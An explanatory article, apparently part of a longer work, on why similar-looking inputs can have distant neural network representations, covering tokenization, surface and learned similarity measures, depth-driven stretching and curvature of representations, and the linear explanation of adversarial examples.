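# Why inputs that look alike can lie far apart in a neural network's representation space

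## Two ways to say that inputs are similar

A neural network turns every input, whether a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers, and all its later computation is arithmetic on those lists. An input's representation at a given stage is the list the network computes from it at that stage. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, so the distance between two inputs' points measures how similar the inputs are for the purposes of the network's later computation. Engineers use these distances to search documents and find duplicates, and researchers use them to study what a model has learned.

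An older and simpler method compares the raw inputs without using the network, by counting shared words or subtracting one picture's pixels from another's. The two methods often agree, since texts on the same subject tend to share vocabulary. But two sentences with exactly the same words may lie far apart in a network's representation space, and two with no words in common may lie close together.

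### From text and pixels to vectors

A language model's input is a sequence of id numbers rather than letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes fragments of words, and each token has its own id. One common method is byte-pair encoding, which *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains with a toy text of ten letters: A B D C A B E C A B. The algorithm counts neighbouring pairs and merges the most common one, A and B, into a new token, AB. The most common pair is then C followed by AB, which it merges into CAB. These two merges shorten the text from ten tokens to five and expand the vocabulary from five tokens to seven. Real tokenizers repeat this tens of thousands of times over a very large body of text. The tokenizer in OpenAI's GPT-4o has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

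Even a trivial change can make a difference at this stage. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence but splits "Anyhow" at the start of one into "Any" and "how". A reader hardly notices the capital letter, but it replaces the single id the network would have received with two others. The ids are labels that carry no information about similarity, so token 11865 need not be closer in meaning to token 11866 than to any other token.

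The network's first step replaces each id with a vector from a learned table and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In the transformer, the standard design for large language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, count from 12 to 96 or more stacked blocks, each containing an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they started from. Stripped to its core, attention is a weighted sum:

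a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over all j ≤ i

Here x_j is the vector of token j, and the weight α_ij is larger the better x_j matches x_i. (Real models multiply the vectors by learned matrices before they compare and add them, and run several such sums in parallel.)

The same chapter illustrates the effect on similar inputs with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version that ends in "wide" instead of "tired". The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. But in a model that processes text from left to right, the sum runs only over earlier tokens, so every vector up to and including the one for "too" is identical in the two sentences at every layer. The vectors can first differ at the last word. A claim that two sentences are close or far apart in a model therefore needs to specify the layer and the token.

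Images need no tokenizer because a digital picture already consists of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Some networks slide small filters across the pixel grid, while others cut it into square patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. In both designs, each layer computes a new representation from the previous layer's.

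Many uses require a single vector for the whole input, called an embedding, which can be computed in more than one way. In *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022) tried three sentence encoders. They averaged the final layer's vectors over all tokens for BERT, a language model from 2018, and for Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further to compare sentences. For SimCSE, they took the vector of one special marker token and passed it through an additional trained layer. These models are small compared with today's leading systems. Most measurements in the field come from small open models, because reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights.

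### Likeness on the surface

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of one string and the first j symbols of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and every other value follows from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = the smallest of: 1 + D(i−1, j); 1 + D(i, j−1); s + D(i−1, j−1)

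where s is 0 if the two current symbols match and 1 if they do not. The options correspond to deleting a symbol, inserting one, and substituting one for another. Filling in the table row by row yields the distance between the full strings in its last corner. For "intention" and "execution", Jurafsky and Martin get 5: delete the i, change n to e and t to x, insert a c, change n to u. If a substitution costs 2 instead of 1, as in a variant they also describe, the answer is 8. The symbols can equally well be whole words.

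Jaccard overlap compares the sets of words A and B that two texts contain:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of distinct words they share over the number of distinct words in either. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores order entirely. N-gram overlap applies the same fraction to runs of n consecutive words, so that some of the order counts.

Whether two sentences count as nearly the same on the surface depends on the surface measure. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" come from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs with high word overlap. Their Jaccard overlap is 1 for single words. It drops to 0.25 for pairs of adjacent words, because they share only "flights from" and "New York" out of eight distinct pairs, and to 0 for runs of three words. Their edit distance is 4 words, and each is 6 words long.

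For images the usual surface measures are norms of the pixel difference. If x and y are the lists of pixel values of two pictures,

L2 distance = √( Σ (x_i − y_i)² )

L∞ distance = max |x_i − y_i|

L2 distance combines the changes to all the values, while L∞ distance is the size of the largest single change. These two measures, too, can rank pairs of inputs in opposite orders. Brightening every value of a 224-by-224 picture by 2/255, which nobody would notice, gives an L∞ distance of about 0.008 and an L2 distance of about 3. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum, but an L2 distance of only 1.7.

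### Likeness in representation space

In their lecture slides *Embeddings*, Boyd and Syed (2025) say that two vectors should be close if and only if the objects they represent are similar. They add that closeness of vectors is a quantity, whereas similarity of objects is a matter of human judgement. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because similar objects can have distant vectors and dissimilar objects can have close ones.

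Write h(x) for the representation of input x at some layer. Euclidean distance is the same formula as the L2 distance above, with representations in place of pixels:

d(x, y) = √( Σ (h_i(x) − h_i(y))² )

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two vectors by their lengths:

cos(x, y) = h(x) · h(y) / ( ‖h(x)‖ ‖h(y)‖ )

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths because length biases the raw dot product, as Singh (2024) notes in *Natural Language Processing*.

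Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give very different results, even for simple word vectors. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) represents a word by counts of the words that occur near it in Wikipedia. Near "digital", the word "data" occurs 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times; near "information", the counts are 3,982 and 3,325. On these two coordinates, the Euclidean distance between the vectors is about 2,833, which is greater than the length of the vector for "digital". Their cosine is 0.996, because the counts for "information" are much higher but in nearly the same proportions. Whether the distance or the cosine is more relevant depends on the purpose of the comparison. Cosine similarity also has other weaknesses that are relevant to how models treat paraphrases.

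Cosine similarity can also be computed without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed it from the word counts of each sentence and used it to select pairs with high overlap. On this measure, the two flight sentences score exactly 1, even though their meanings differ. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as "flights from New York to Florida", but that pair scores only about 0.73.

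Learned distances also lack a natural unit. A cosine of 0.8 may be high in one model and ordinary in another. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by finding the cutoff that worked best on a separate set of sentence pairs and labeling every test pair above it a paraphrase. "Near" and "far" in representation space are always relative to a cutoff or to other pairs, even if an author doesn't mention the comparison.

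### How far a small change can move a representation

For inputs that consist of continuous numbers, calculus describes what a very small change does. Let f be the function that the network computes from the input up to some layer. Its Jacobian J(x) is a table with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input coordinate, and the entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂f_i/∂x_j, the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For a small change δ,

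f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) δ

The effect of δ depends on its direction as well as its size. Picture all the changes of length 1 as a sphere around the origin. The Jacobian turns this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the Jacobian's singular values. The largest, σ_max, is the greatest factor by which the network stretches any small change at that point:

‖J(x) δ‖ ≤ σ_max ‖δ‖

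For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. A step of 0.01 along the first coordinate moves the representation by 0.1, while the same step along the second moves it by only 0.001, a hundredth as far. A real image network has 150,528 or more input directions, so there are many chances for at least a few to be ones where a small step moves the representation far.

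The bound is local. Over a longer step the Jacobian changes, so a guarantee requires the largest σ_max anywhere along the path. The bound is also an upper limit, and a typical change may be much smaller. Text adds another difficulty because tokens are discrete, so no infinitely small step leads from "tired" to "wide". Researchers can compute a Jacobian with respect to the vectors that replace the token ids, but exchanging one word for another is a finite step in that space, and the Jacobian at the starting point may predict its effect poorly.

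### Near or far, on the surface and in meaning

Two inputs can be similar on the surface, in meaning, in both ways, or in neither. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard overlap of single words.

| Surface | Meaning | Two sentences | Overlap | Two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | "The team toured Australia in 1953" / "In 1953 the team toured Australia" | 1 | A photograph and a copy brightened by 2/255 |
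| Near | Far | "Flights from New York to Florida" / "Flights from Florida to New York" | 1 | One street scene with the traffic light at red, then at green |
| Far | Near | "The doctor postponed the operation" / "Surgery was delayed by his physician" | 0 | A zebra, photographed again after the camera has moved by one stripe's width |
| Far | Far | "The doctor postponed the operation" / "Flights from New York to Florida" | 0 | A bowl of fruit and a suspension bridge |

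The sentences about Australia, shortened from an example by Zhang and colleagues, have the same overlap as the flight sentences, and both pairs differ only in word order. Moving the date in the Australia sentences keeps the meaning, while swapping the cities in the flight sentences reverses the journey. A formula that uses only the set of words cannot distinguish these two cases. Comparing images pixel by pixel has the same problem. The change in the traffic light affects a few hundred of about fifty thousand pixels, but a driver has to act on it. The shift in the zebra picture swaps black for white across most of the animal, but the picture still shows the same thing.

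The pair about the doctor is not an isolated case either. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives the examples "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words but give the same advice. He also shows that deleting the single word "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

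In ordinary collections of text, though, similar wording and similar meaning mostly go together. Peng and colleagues measured Jaccard overlap in a set of sentence pairs from news articles and found an average of 56% for paraphrases and 43% for other pairs. Among tweets that linked to the same article, the averages were 29% and 8%. A program that counted shared words would therefore do fairly well on such data, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model represents anything more. The gap closes only in collections that people build to break this link, such as PAWS. In the part of PAWS drawn from Quora questions, paraphrases overlap by 95% and non-paraphrases by 97%.

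### When a large distance is a mistake

The same learned distance can be right for one pair of sentences and wrong for another. A large distance between the two flight sentences is justified, because a traveller who confused them would end up in the wrong state. But if the model places the two sentences about the postponed operation equally far apart, it has failed to capture that they report the same event.

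People often confuse these two kinds of similarity because "inputs that look alike lie far apart" sounds like a defect. It is a defect for an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the model misjudges it, but it is a success for a word-order pair such as the flight sentences, which differ in meaning. If a study averages over all pairs with similar surfaces and finds that their representations are widely scattered, the average cannot show whether the model is fragile or is correctly separating different meanings. Small distances can also indicate a fault. If the two flight sentences have almost the same representation despite their different meanings, the model shows excessive invariance.

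Telling the cases apart requires a judgement of meaning from outside the model, and such judgements are somewhat imprecise. Wahle points out that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are interchangeable in many conversations, although disliking chihuahuas is not the same as disliking dogs. Zhang and colleagues had five people judge each of their pairs. Individual verdicts matched the majority more than nine times in ten, but the raters split three to two on whether asking why 20th-century music differs so much from 21st-century music is the same as asking why 21st-century music differs so much from 20th-century music. For some pairs, there may be no correct answer. Whether a distance is mistaken also depends on the task. A program that sorts photographs into streets and kitchens loses nothing by giving the red light and the green light the same representation, but a program that steers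 a car has to distinguish them.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations of why surface distance and learned distance differ. The first is that a network's nonlinear layers stretch and bend the input space, so a short step in some directions becomes a long one in the representation. The second is that training rewards the use of any pattern that helps predict the right answer, including patterns that people overlook, and two inputs that look the same to a person may differ in those patterns. The third is that models assign far more inputs to each concept than a person would, so almost any picture is a short step away from inputs that the model assigns to some other concept.

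## First explanation: nonlinear layers stretch and bend the input space

If a layer only multiplied its input by a matrix and added a constant, it would stretch the input space by the same amounts everywhere. Straight lines would stay straight, and a single layer could replace a stack of them. Networks therefore apply a nonlinear function between the multiplications, commonly the rectified linear unit, relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. According to the first explanation, this function is why inputs that look alike can end up far apart. It lets each layer stretch some regions more than others and fold the space over, and these distortions multiply across layers.

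The best argument for this view is that some tasks can't be done without such distortion.

### A task that requires a bend

Exclusive-or takes two numbers, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This puts (0,1) and (1,0) in one class and (0,0) and (1,1) in the other. Plotted, the four inputs are the corners of a square. Each corner's two nearest neighbours, at distance 1, belong to the other class, and the only other member of its own class is at the opposite corner, √2 away. Classifying each input by its nearest neighbours would therefore get all four wrong. This standard example comes from section 6.1 of the textbook *Deep Learning*, which Ma (2025) recaps in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*.

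No linear map can repair this. Let f(x) = Wx + b, for any matrix W and constant b. Then

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

because both sides equal W(1,1) + 2b. Suppose f sent both members of the first class to a point p and both members of the second to a point q. The equation would then read 2p = 2q, so p and q would be the same point. A linear map that gathers each class together also merges the two classes.

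Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve the problem. Let h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and let the output be h1 − 2h2.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum x1 + x2 is linear and merges (0,1) with (1,0). Without the relu, h2 would be −1 for the input (0,0), and the hidden points would be (0,−1), (1,0) and (2,1). These lie on a straight line with the second class in the middle, so no single straight cut could separate it from both ends. The relu raises the −1 to 0, which moves the first point off that line and makes a straight cut possible. In the input space, this cut corresponds to two parallel lines, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5.

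The distances also depend on the layer. The points (0,0) and (1,1) belong to the same class, but the hidden layer moves them further apart, from √2 ≈ 1.41 to √5 ≈ 2.24, and only the output layer brings them together.

A similar argument applies whenever nearly identical inputs need different answers. Suppose two inputs lie 0.01 apart and the network's outputs for them have to lie 1 apart. Then somewhere on the straight line between the inputs, the largest singular value of the Jacobian must be at least 100, since otherwise the output could not have moved so far. The traffic light that changes from red to green is a case of this kind. A network that gets it right has to stretch the input space in the direction of those few hundred pixels. (A bend is not necessary for stretching as such, and the second explanation starts from the claim that a linear model is enough to produce adversarial examples.)

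### From one layer to many

Small stretches in many layers can compound into a large one. If each of 20 layers stretches a distance by a factor of 1.3, the total stretch is 1.3^20, or about 190. But the factors multiply only if the layers all stretch in the same places, and it isn't obvious that the layers of a real network do. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analyzed networks with random weights, so their result reflects depth alone and not any particular task.

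In their network, the inputs to the units of layer l are

h^l = W^l φ(h^(l−1)) + b^l

where φ is a nonlinear function, here tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights have mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer below, and the biases b have mean zero and variance σ_b². When the layers are very wide, each unit adds up so many random terms that averages over the units become predictable.

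The first of these averages is the squared length of h per unit. It settles at a fixed value q*, often within 4 layers, almost regardless of the input. After that, what distinguishes two inputs is the angle between their vectors. Poole and colleagues track it with a correlation coefficient c, which is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and they derive a formula that gives c at one layer from c at the layer before. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. The fate of two inputs that are almost identical depends on the slope of the formula at that point:

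χ1 = σ_w² × the average of φ′(√q* z)², where z is a standard Gaussian variable

If the correlation between two inputs is 1 − ε at one layer, it is approximately 1 − χ1 ε at the next. When χ1 is below 1, the gap ε shrinks at every layer and neighbouring inputs converge, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, χ1 is above 1, so the gap grows and the inputs separate.

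χ1 measures the growth of the *squared* distance between two vectors, because for vectors of the same length that squared distance is proportional to 1 − c. The stretch in the compounding example applies to the distance itself, so a stretch of 1.3 corresponds to χ1 = 1.69. A network with χ1 = 1.3 stretches distances by a factor of only 1.14 per layer, or about 14 over 20 layers instead of 190. χ1 is also an average over random directions, while the largest singular value gives the stretch in the worst direction, which can be much larger.

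A network's regime depends on the balance between its weights and biases. Both inputs receive the same biases, which makes their vectors more alike, while large weights push the units into the bent part of tanh and make the vectors less alike. As σ_w rises with the biases' variance fixed, the correlation of any two inputs first tends to 1, then to some value between 0 and 1, and finally to 0, which means the vectors are at right angles. The correlation takes about 20 layers to approach its limit. The distance between the vectors is also limited because their lengths are fixed. With χ1 = 1.69, a pair that starts at c = 0.9999 needs 13 or 14 layers to get down to about 0.9, and the growth in distance levels off soon afterwards. Only pairs that start out very close can therefore separate by the factor of 190, and these are the pairs a reader would call alike.

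### Curves that get longer without getting straighter

Poole and colleagues then replaced the pair of inputs by a whole circle of them and followed the circle through the layers. The curvature of a curve at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. Magnifying a circle by a factor of 2 doubles its length and halves its curvature, so its total turning, which is curvature added up along the length, stays at one full turn. A chaotic network behaves differently. With κ for the curvature, scaled to remove the effect of width,

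(κ^l)² = 3χ2/χ1² + (κ^(l−1))²/χ1

where χ2 is defined like χ1 but with the second derivative of φ, so that it measures how strongly the function itself bends. The last term shows stretching flattening out the old bends. The other term adds new bends at every layer. The two effects balance when κ² = 3χ2/(χ1(χ1 − 1)), so the local curvature levels off at a fixed value. But the length of the curve keeps growing by a factor of √χ1 per layer, and a curve that gets longer while it bends as sharply as before must turn more and more in total. The total turning therefore grows exponentially with depth. Simulations with 1,000 units per layer matched these predictions closely.

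Adding depth can lengthen the curve more than adding width. Poole and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the curve's length (again scaled for width) can grow no faster than the square root of the number of units.

*Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) summarises a companion result about how the length of a path through the input space, such as a gradual blend of one picture into another, changes from layer to layer. For random networks with a clipped version of tanh, the expected length is at least of the order of the original length times a constant raised to the power of the depth. In very wide layers without biases, the constant is about √σ_w, so weights with σ_w = 4 would double the path's length at each layer. The number of times that units switch between the flat and sloping parts of their activation function along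 the path grows in proportion to its length. The full paper, *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), shows that in an image network the path gets shorter at the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values into one.

Not all deep networks produce exponential growth. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that in relu networks with the standard random initialisation, the expected length of a curve shrinks slightly with depth instead of growing. They present this as a correction of a widespread belief. The formula for χ1 helps explain the result. The slope of relu is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the other half, so the average of its square is ½. The standard initialisation sets σ_w² to 2, which gives χ1 = 1, the border between order and chaos. Squared distances then stay the same on average, and since the average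 of a length can't exceed the square root of its average square, average lengths stay the same or fall. The theory therefore shows that depth can turn small differences into large ones, but whether it does depends on the scale of the weights and on the nonlinear function.

### What training changes

The main limit of these theorems is that they all concern random weights. Networks in practical use are trained, and training changes the weights in ways the theorems do not cover. The networks in the proofs also lack attention, and unlike a transformer's layers, theirs do not add their output to their input.

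Raghu and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, starting once with large weights (σ_w² = 16) and once with small ones (σ_w² = 3). At each layer, they measured the length of the image of a loop through two of the digits. With the large weights, training shortened the loop's image in all the later layers, and only the first layer seemed to lengthen it. With the small weights, training made the image longer. They conclude that training trades the ability to fit complicated functions against stability. If that holds more widely, the amount a trained network stretches its inputs is closer to what its task requires than to what one would predict from its initial weights.

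Trained and untrained language models also differ geometrically. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows the path that a document's representation takes from layer to layer. In trained models the path ends in one region of the phase diagram, while in untrained models it drifts away from that region, so one can tell the models apart without looking at their output. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how sharply the path of representations turns from token to token within a text. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, this curvature starts high in all layers, drops abruptly in the early and middle layers after about 0.7% of training, and ends up lowest in the middle layers. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language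 Models* (2026) reports that curvature also declines in the smaller Pythia-1B, mostly in the middle and upper layers.

Training on text seems to straighten some paths, which counts against a simple version of the first explanation, in which more processing means more tangling. But a straighter path is not necessarily shorter. A linear map has no curvature, yet it can stretch some directions far more than others. Low curvature is therefore evidence against bending, but it does not measure stretching.

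### How curved are trained language models?

The published measurements seem to contradict one another, partly because "curvature" stands for several different quantities.

The lowest figure comes from Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. He hypothesizes that a model's hidden states lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. He tested six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer from Wikipedia passages. He fitted a plane to each state's nearest neighbours and computed the share of their variance that lies off the plane. This share was on the order of 10^-5 in all layers. It is a proportion, so it cannot be compared with κ in the formula above, which is an inverse radius. He also estimated that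 the states vary in only about 19 to 22 independent directions at the layer where that number peaks, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, found plainly curved shapes in the representations of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentence templates in which one quantity varies, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. They ran the sentences through the model and plotted the layer 19 representations along the few directions of greatest variation. The days form a loop. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. The researchers show these shapes in plots but don't give a curvature number comparable to Mabrok's.

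Such pictures are weak evidence alone, because plots of the main directions of variation tend to show arcs for any data that change gradually. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also changed the representations while the model was running. When they moved a representation step by step from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

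*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, provides a sharper test by comparing movement along a curve with movement along a straight line. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one approximated the same distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, the representations moved along a curve. The researchers then took representations from lists with mean 300 and pushed them halfway along the straight line towards those for mean 700. If the path were straight, the model should have predicted numbers around 500 with the usual spread, but the spread was much too large. Pushing the representations along a fitted curve instead kept the predictions close to the intended shape. A probe trained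 to tell mean 300 from mean 350 also worked on nearby means but became less accurate on means further away, which would not happen if one direction encoded the mean throughout.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a clearer example in a small model trained on images of a car in a valley. The representations of the car's positions form a curve. Moving along the curve moves the car smoothly in the predicted picture, but moving in a straight line between two points on it produces garbled pictures. Some of these straight lines also cross another part of the curve, which makes the car jump to a different place.

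Other studies follow one prompt through the layers and measure how sharply its path turns. This is also called curvature, but it has little to do with how far apart two inputs lie at any one layer. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports average angles of 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts in three small models, and 0.27 to 0.31 for prompts that differ only in wording. With random embeddings, the differences between kinds of prompt almost vanished. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) finds that these paths are more curved than randomly generated ones in models such as BERT and RoBERTa. A layer-to-layer angle of 0.8 radians is compatible with Mabrok's 10^-5, because a prompt's path can turn sharply between layers while the states at each layer form an almost flat sheet.

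The largest language model with a stated size in these studies has 8 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to today's leading models.

### Tokens whose surroundings are not smooth

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the smoothness assumption itself. They worked with the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed them. (They call these token embeddings, although each vector stands for one token and not for a whole input.)

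Robinson and colleagues counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token, then increased r. On a smooth surface with d dimensions and not too much curvature, the count grows like r^d, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 4 on a sheet and by 8 in a solid. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius then gives a straight line with slope d. A statistically significant change of slope therefore means that the token's surroundings are not a smooth surface of that kind. They used a strict p-value threshold of 0.001 and corrected for the large number of tokens tested. They also tested a looser assumption, which allows the dimension to fall, but not rise, as the radius grows.

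| Model | Tokens | Reject a smooth surface | Reject the looser assumption (small radius / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the first test. A token that passes may still lack smooth surroundings, since passing means only that the test found no problem. A failure can mean either a true singularity, such as a sharp point or a place where the surface pinches together, or a smooth surface that curves more tightly than the test allows for.

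Many of the tokens that fail are beginnings or fragments of words. Some of those that fail the looser test have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "monitor", or are part of words that do. For example, "aunder" is part of "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. Robinson and colleagues suggest that small changes of wording near such tokens can cause large changes in a model's behaviour, which would be a direct way for inputs that look alike to get distant representations. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities carry through to the output of a generic transformer, even with a long context. They did not measure whether prompts containing these tokens get less stable answers, leaving that to future experiments.

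Mabrok also lists ambiguous words among the places where smoothness may fail. He writes that a word's representation may shift rapidly between distant regions when the context settles its meaning. His other examples are changes in which attention head dominates and memorised training examples that sit apart from everything else. These are conjectures rather than measurements, but an average of 10^-5 is compatible with a few abrupt jumps, and a few may be enough to explain why two similar inputs have distant representations.

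### Does a difference of scale reconcile the findings?

A circle is nearly flat close up, so a surface could be flat by Mabrok's measure and still bend into the loops that Bhalla and colleagues found. How flat it looks is easy to calculate. Spread points evenly along an arc, fit the best straight line through them, and take the share of their variance that lies off the line:

| Part of the circle | Share of variance off the line |
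|---|---|
| 360° | 50% |
| 180° | 16% |
| 60° | 1.8% |
| 20° | 0.2% |
| 1.4° | 0.001% |

For short arcs, the share is about α²/15, where α is half the arc's angle in radians. Mabrok's figure of 10^-5 is the 0.001% in the last row, so it is consistent even with a closed loop like the days of the week, provided each neighbourhood covers no more than about 1.4° of the loop.

His neighbourhoods were probably not so small. If 1,800 points are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the 20 nearest to the centre extend to about 80% of the ball's radius, because nearly all the ball's volume is close to its edge. Real hidden states are more clustered, since the same word recurs in similar contexts, so their neighbourhoods may well be tighter. But in that case the neighbours are mostly near-copies of one another, and the flatness of a cluster of "Monday" states doesn't show what the path from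 Monday to Thursday looks like.

Two other differences probably matter as much as scale. The first is that random Wikipedia passages almost never differ only in temperature, so a temperature curve contributes very little to the variance in any of Mabrok's neighbourhoods, while in the templates of Bhalla and colleagues temperature is the main thing that varies. The second is the number of dimensions in the fitted plane, which affects the share of variance that lies off it. Forty points span at most 39 dimensions, so a 35-dimensional plane fitted to 40 neighbours would leave little variance off the plane, however curved the surface was.

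Mabrok's results conflict with those of Robinson and colleagues mostly because they measured different layers. Robinson and colleagues studied the vectors before the first layer. Mabrok also gets anomalous results there, so he restricts his claim to the layers after it, and he infers that the model's processing creates the smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues' results also depend on scale. Around the typical GPT2 token, the estimated dimension is 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones. Mabrok recommends comparing estimates at several radii because a dimension that changes with the radius is a sign that the points do not lie on a single well-defined surface.

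One could test the reconciliation by applying Mabrok's measure to the temperature or weekday sentences and gradually enlarging the neighbourhoods. If scale is the explanation, the share off the plane should start tiny and grow roughly with the square of the neighbourhood's width. For now, the evidence that paths for particular concepts bend over long distances is stronger than the evidence that everything is flat over short ones, because it includes interventions that changed the models' output. If a learned distance is measured in a straight line, it closely approximates the distance along a smooth path between close neighbours, but it is too short by a third or more between opposite points of a loop. Points halfway along that straight line may not correspond to any input.

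## Second explanation: models respond to features that people overlook

Supporters of the second explanation doubt that the change to the input is small. The first explanation assumes that it is, and that the network makes it large. If every pixel value in a photograph shifts by a few hundredths, the photograph looks the same to a person, but human eyesight is only one way to measure a picture. If the shifts line up with a pattern that the network uses to tell classes apart, the picture has changed a great deal by the network's measure, and its representation moves accordingly.

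### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the case with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Let x be the image, w the weights and η the change to the image. The output then goes from w · x to w · x + w · η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the change that raises the output most adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

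η = ε sign(w), so w · η = ε m n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the picture is, while the effect on the output grows with n.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 8/255, or about 0.031, the output moves by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96 when the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights. When the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, which is about 55 times less. Yet the two changes are equally large on both of the usual pixel measures, with an L∞ distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 1.74.

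The Jacobian of this model's linear unit is its row of weights, and its only singular value is the length of that row, 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55. The unit therefore shrinks every Euclidean distance to 55% or less of its original size, rather than stretching it. Its output moves by 0.96 because the two pictures were already 1.74 apart. People overlook that difference because it is spread so thinly over the pixels.

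Smaller weights in models for larger pictures would slow the growth with n but not cancel it. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the effect of the matched change still grows in proportion to √n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as the small picture, so the matched change would move the output by about 6.7, while the random one would still move it by about 0.017.

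To apply the idea to deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to change to make the network's answer worse:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ loss)

They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per image, and it would work poorly if the loss curved sharply within a distance of ε. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. A change of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Another linear classifier, which told 3s from 7s, went from a 1.6% error rate to 99%. Models without hidden layers thus failed at least as badly as a deep network, which is hard to explain if the cause is extreme nonlinearity.

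Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the deeper network on digits with random noise of the same size, but its error rate on adversarial examples was still 86% to 90%, depending on the kind of noise. When they trained it on adversarial examples instead, the rate fell to 17.9%. This fits the √n calculation, since random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

The linear argument explains how a model can be sensitive to changes people don't notice, but not why training would produce weights that make it so.

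### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

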